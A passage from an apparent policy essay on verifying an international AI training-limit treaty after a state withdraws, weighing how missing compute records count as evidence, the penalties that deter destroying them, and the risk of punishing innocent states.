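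The rows should be read with caution because the results depend on the starting estimate. A friendly government might start at 1% and a rival at 30%. With a 10% loss rate, the same missing log would raise their estimates to 7% and 77%. Both could do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree. An independent panel would also have to choose a starting figure, but it could at least explain its choice and apply the same figure to every state.

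Missing records alone will rarely satisfy a tribunal with a high standard of proof. They could raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 95% only if no more than about one compliant state in 200 lacked its records. Other evidence can bring the probability much closer to 95%. Suppose an allegation like the engineer's is five times as likely when a violation took place as when it didn't. Adding it to the missing records raises the probability from 47% to 82%. If half of compliant states withhold records, the missing records and the allegation together raise it only to 47%.

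This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. That assumption is often wrong for records, because one flood can destroy the job logs and the power logs in the same room. A verifier that counted them as two separate suspicious losses would wrongly accuse the state of destroying records.

### Why a violator would destroy its records

A violator will destroy its records whenever it expects missing records to cost less than being found out. More precisely, let *F* be the cost to the state of a proven violation and *M* the cost of missing records. The verifier proves the violation with probability *p* if the records survive and *q* if they don't, and it notices the loss with probability *r*. Destroying the records pays if

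*r* × *M* < (*p* − *q*) × *F*.

Suppose the penalty for the violation, *F*, is 100 in any unit. The verifier would prove the violation 60% of the time with the records and 15% of the time without them, and would notice missing records 90% of the time. The state then has a reason to keep the records only if the penalty for losing them exceeds 50, half the penalty for the violation. A fine like the $4 million that J.P. Morgan paid for its lost messages would not deter a government hiding a model.

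Copies of the records held abroad can lower the penalty needed. If they raise the verifier's chance of proving the violation without the state's own archive from 15% to 50%, a penalty of just over 11 is enough. This is a strong reason to have states deposit records abroad while they are still members, because a small penalty does much less damage when it falls on an innocent state.

Heavier penalties for missing records also encourage forgery. If half of the violators who would have deleted their logs forged them instead, missing records would raise the estimated chance of a violation only to 31%. Verifiers should therefore keep testing the records that states do produce.

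### Remedies after exit

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, use more intrusive checks, or demand that the state switch off some of its chips. Most of these responses need the state's cooperation, which a former member may refuse. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate either as a sign of a substantive violation or as a procedural violation. The procedural option is safer as an automatic rule because the panel doesn't have to guess what the missing files contained.

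A panel can apply a *presumption* without any help from the departing state. The presumption should be no broader than the gap in the records. The panel could assume that the chips did as much training as they could during the missing hours, then check whether that would have broken the limit. The suspected data center needs about six days to reach the limit, so a two-day gap could hide only about a third of the training needed to reach it. A gap of seventeen and a half days could hide the whole suspected run, and the state would have to rebut the presumption with invoices, electricity bills or other evidence. The panel would need to add separate gaps together and account for the MIRI draft's lower limit for models that predate the agreement, which takes only 14 hours to reach.

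Money is easier to collect if it is already outside the state. Each member could place a deposit with a bank in a neutral country when it joins and recover it in stages as the retention period runs out. If a member failed to produce its records, the bank would pay out on the panel's order. This should work fairly well against small and medium-sized states. A major power would probably accept losing any deposit it had been willing to make if it thought a secret model would give it a military advantage.

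Countries that export chips could refuse to sell the former member more chips, spare parts or software updates until it produced the records. They wouldn't need jurisdiction over the former member, since they would be restricting their own companies. But the threat would have no force if they had already stopped all sales when the state left, so they would have to keep some sales available, such as chips for hospitals under supervision. The threat would also have little effect on a state that makes its own chips.

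The remaining members could also bar the state from rejoining. This is the easiest penalty to impose and probably the worst, because it keeps a suspected violator outside the limits on training. It would be better to readmit the state if it hands over whatever records survive and accepts extra inspections.

### The risk of punishing an innocent state

In the example with accidental losses, if the members punished every state with missing records, they would punish 17 states, 9 of them innocent. If half of the compliant states were protecting secrets, 45 of the 53 punished states would be innocent. Governments would notice this before signing, and some that intended to comply might stay out.

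A strong presumption also gives rivals a reason to destroy evidence. An intelligence service could break into a former member's archive, wipe a few weeks of logs and then accuse the state of hiding a training run. The commentary on Rule 37(e) lists malicious software attacks among the ways a party may lose information despite taking reasonable steps, although judges may ask how well the party protected itself. An AI panel should accept the same defense and be especially careful when the accuser would benefit from a finding of guilt.

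The most severe penalties should require a finding that the state, or someone acting for it, destroyed or withheld the records to keep them from the verifier. The agreement can also define in advance reasonable steps for preserving records, such as keeping two copies in different places, regularly testing that files can still be read, and reporting any loss within days. A state that took those steps and still lost a file would face no presumption against it.

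A rule based only on intent would reward states that fake accidents convincingly, so any unexcused loss of records should also have a modest fixed cost, perhaps a tenth of the deposit. Honest states could avoid most of that cost by sending a copy abroad. Larger penalties should be reversible where possible. Money should be held for several years before anyone spends it, and chip sales should resume if the files turn up. North Korea handed over plant records five years after it announced its withdrawal. A government that inherits a penalty also has more reason to search the archives if finding the records would end it.
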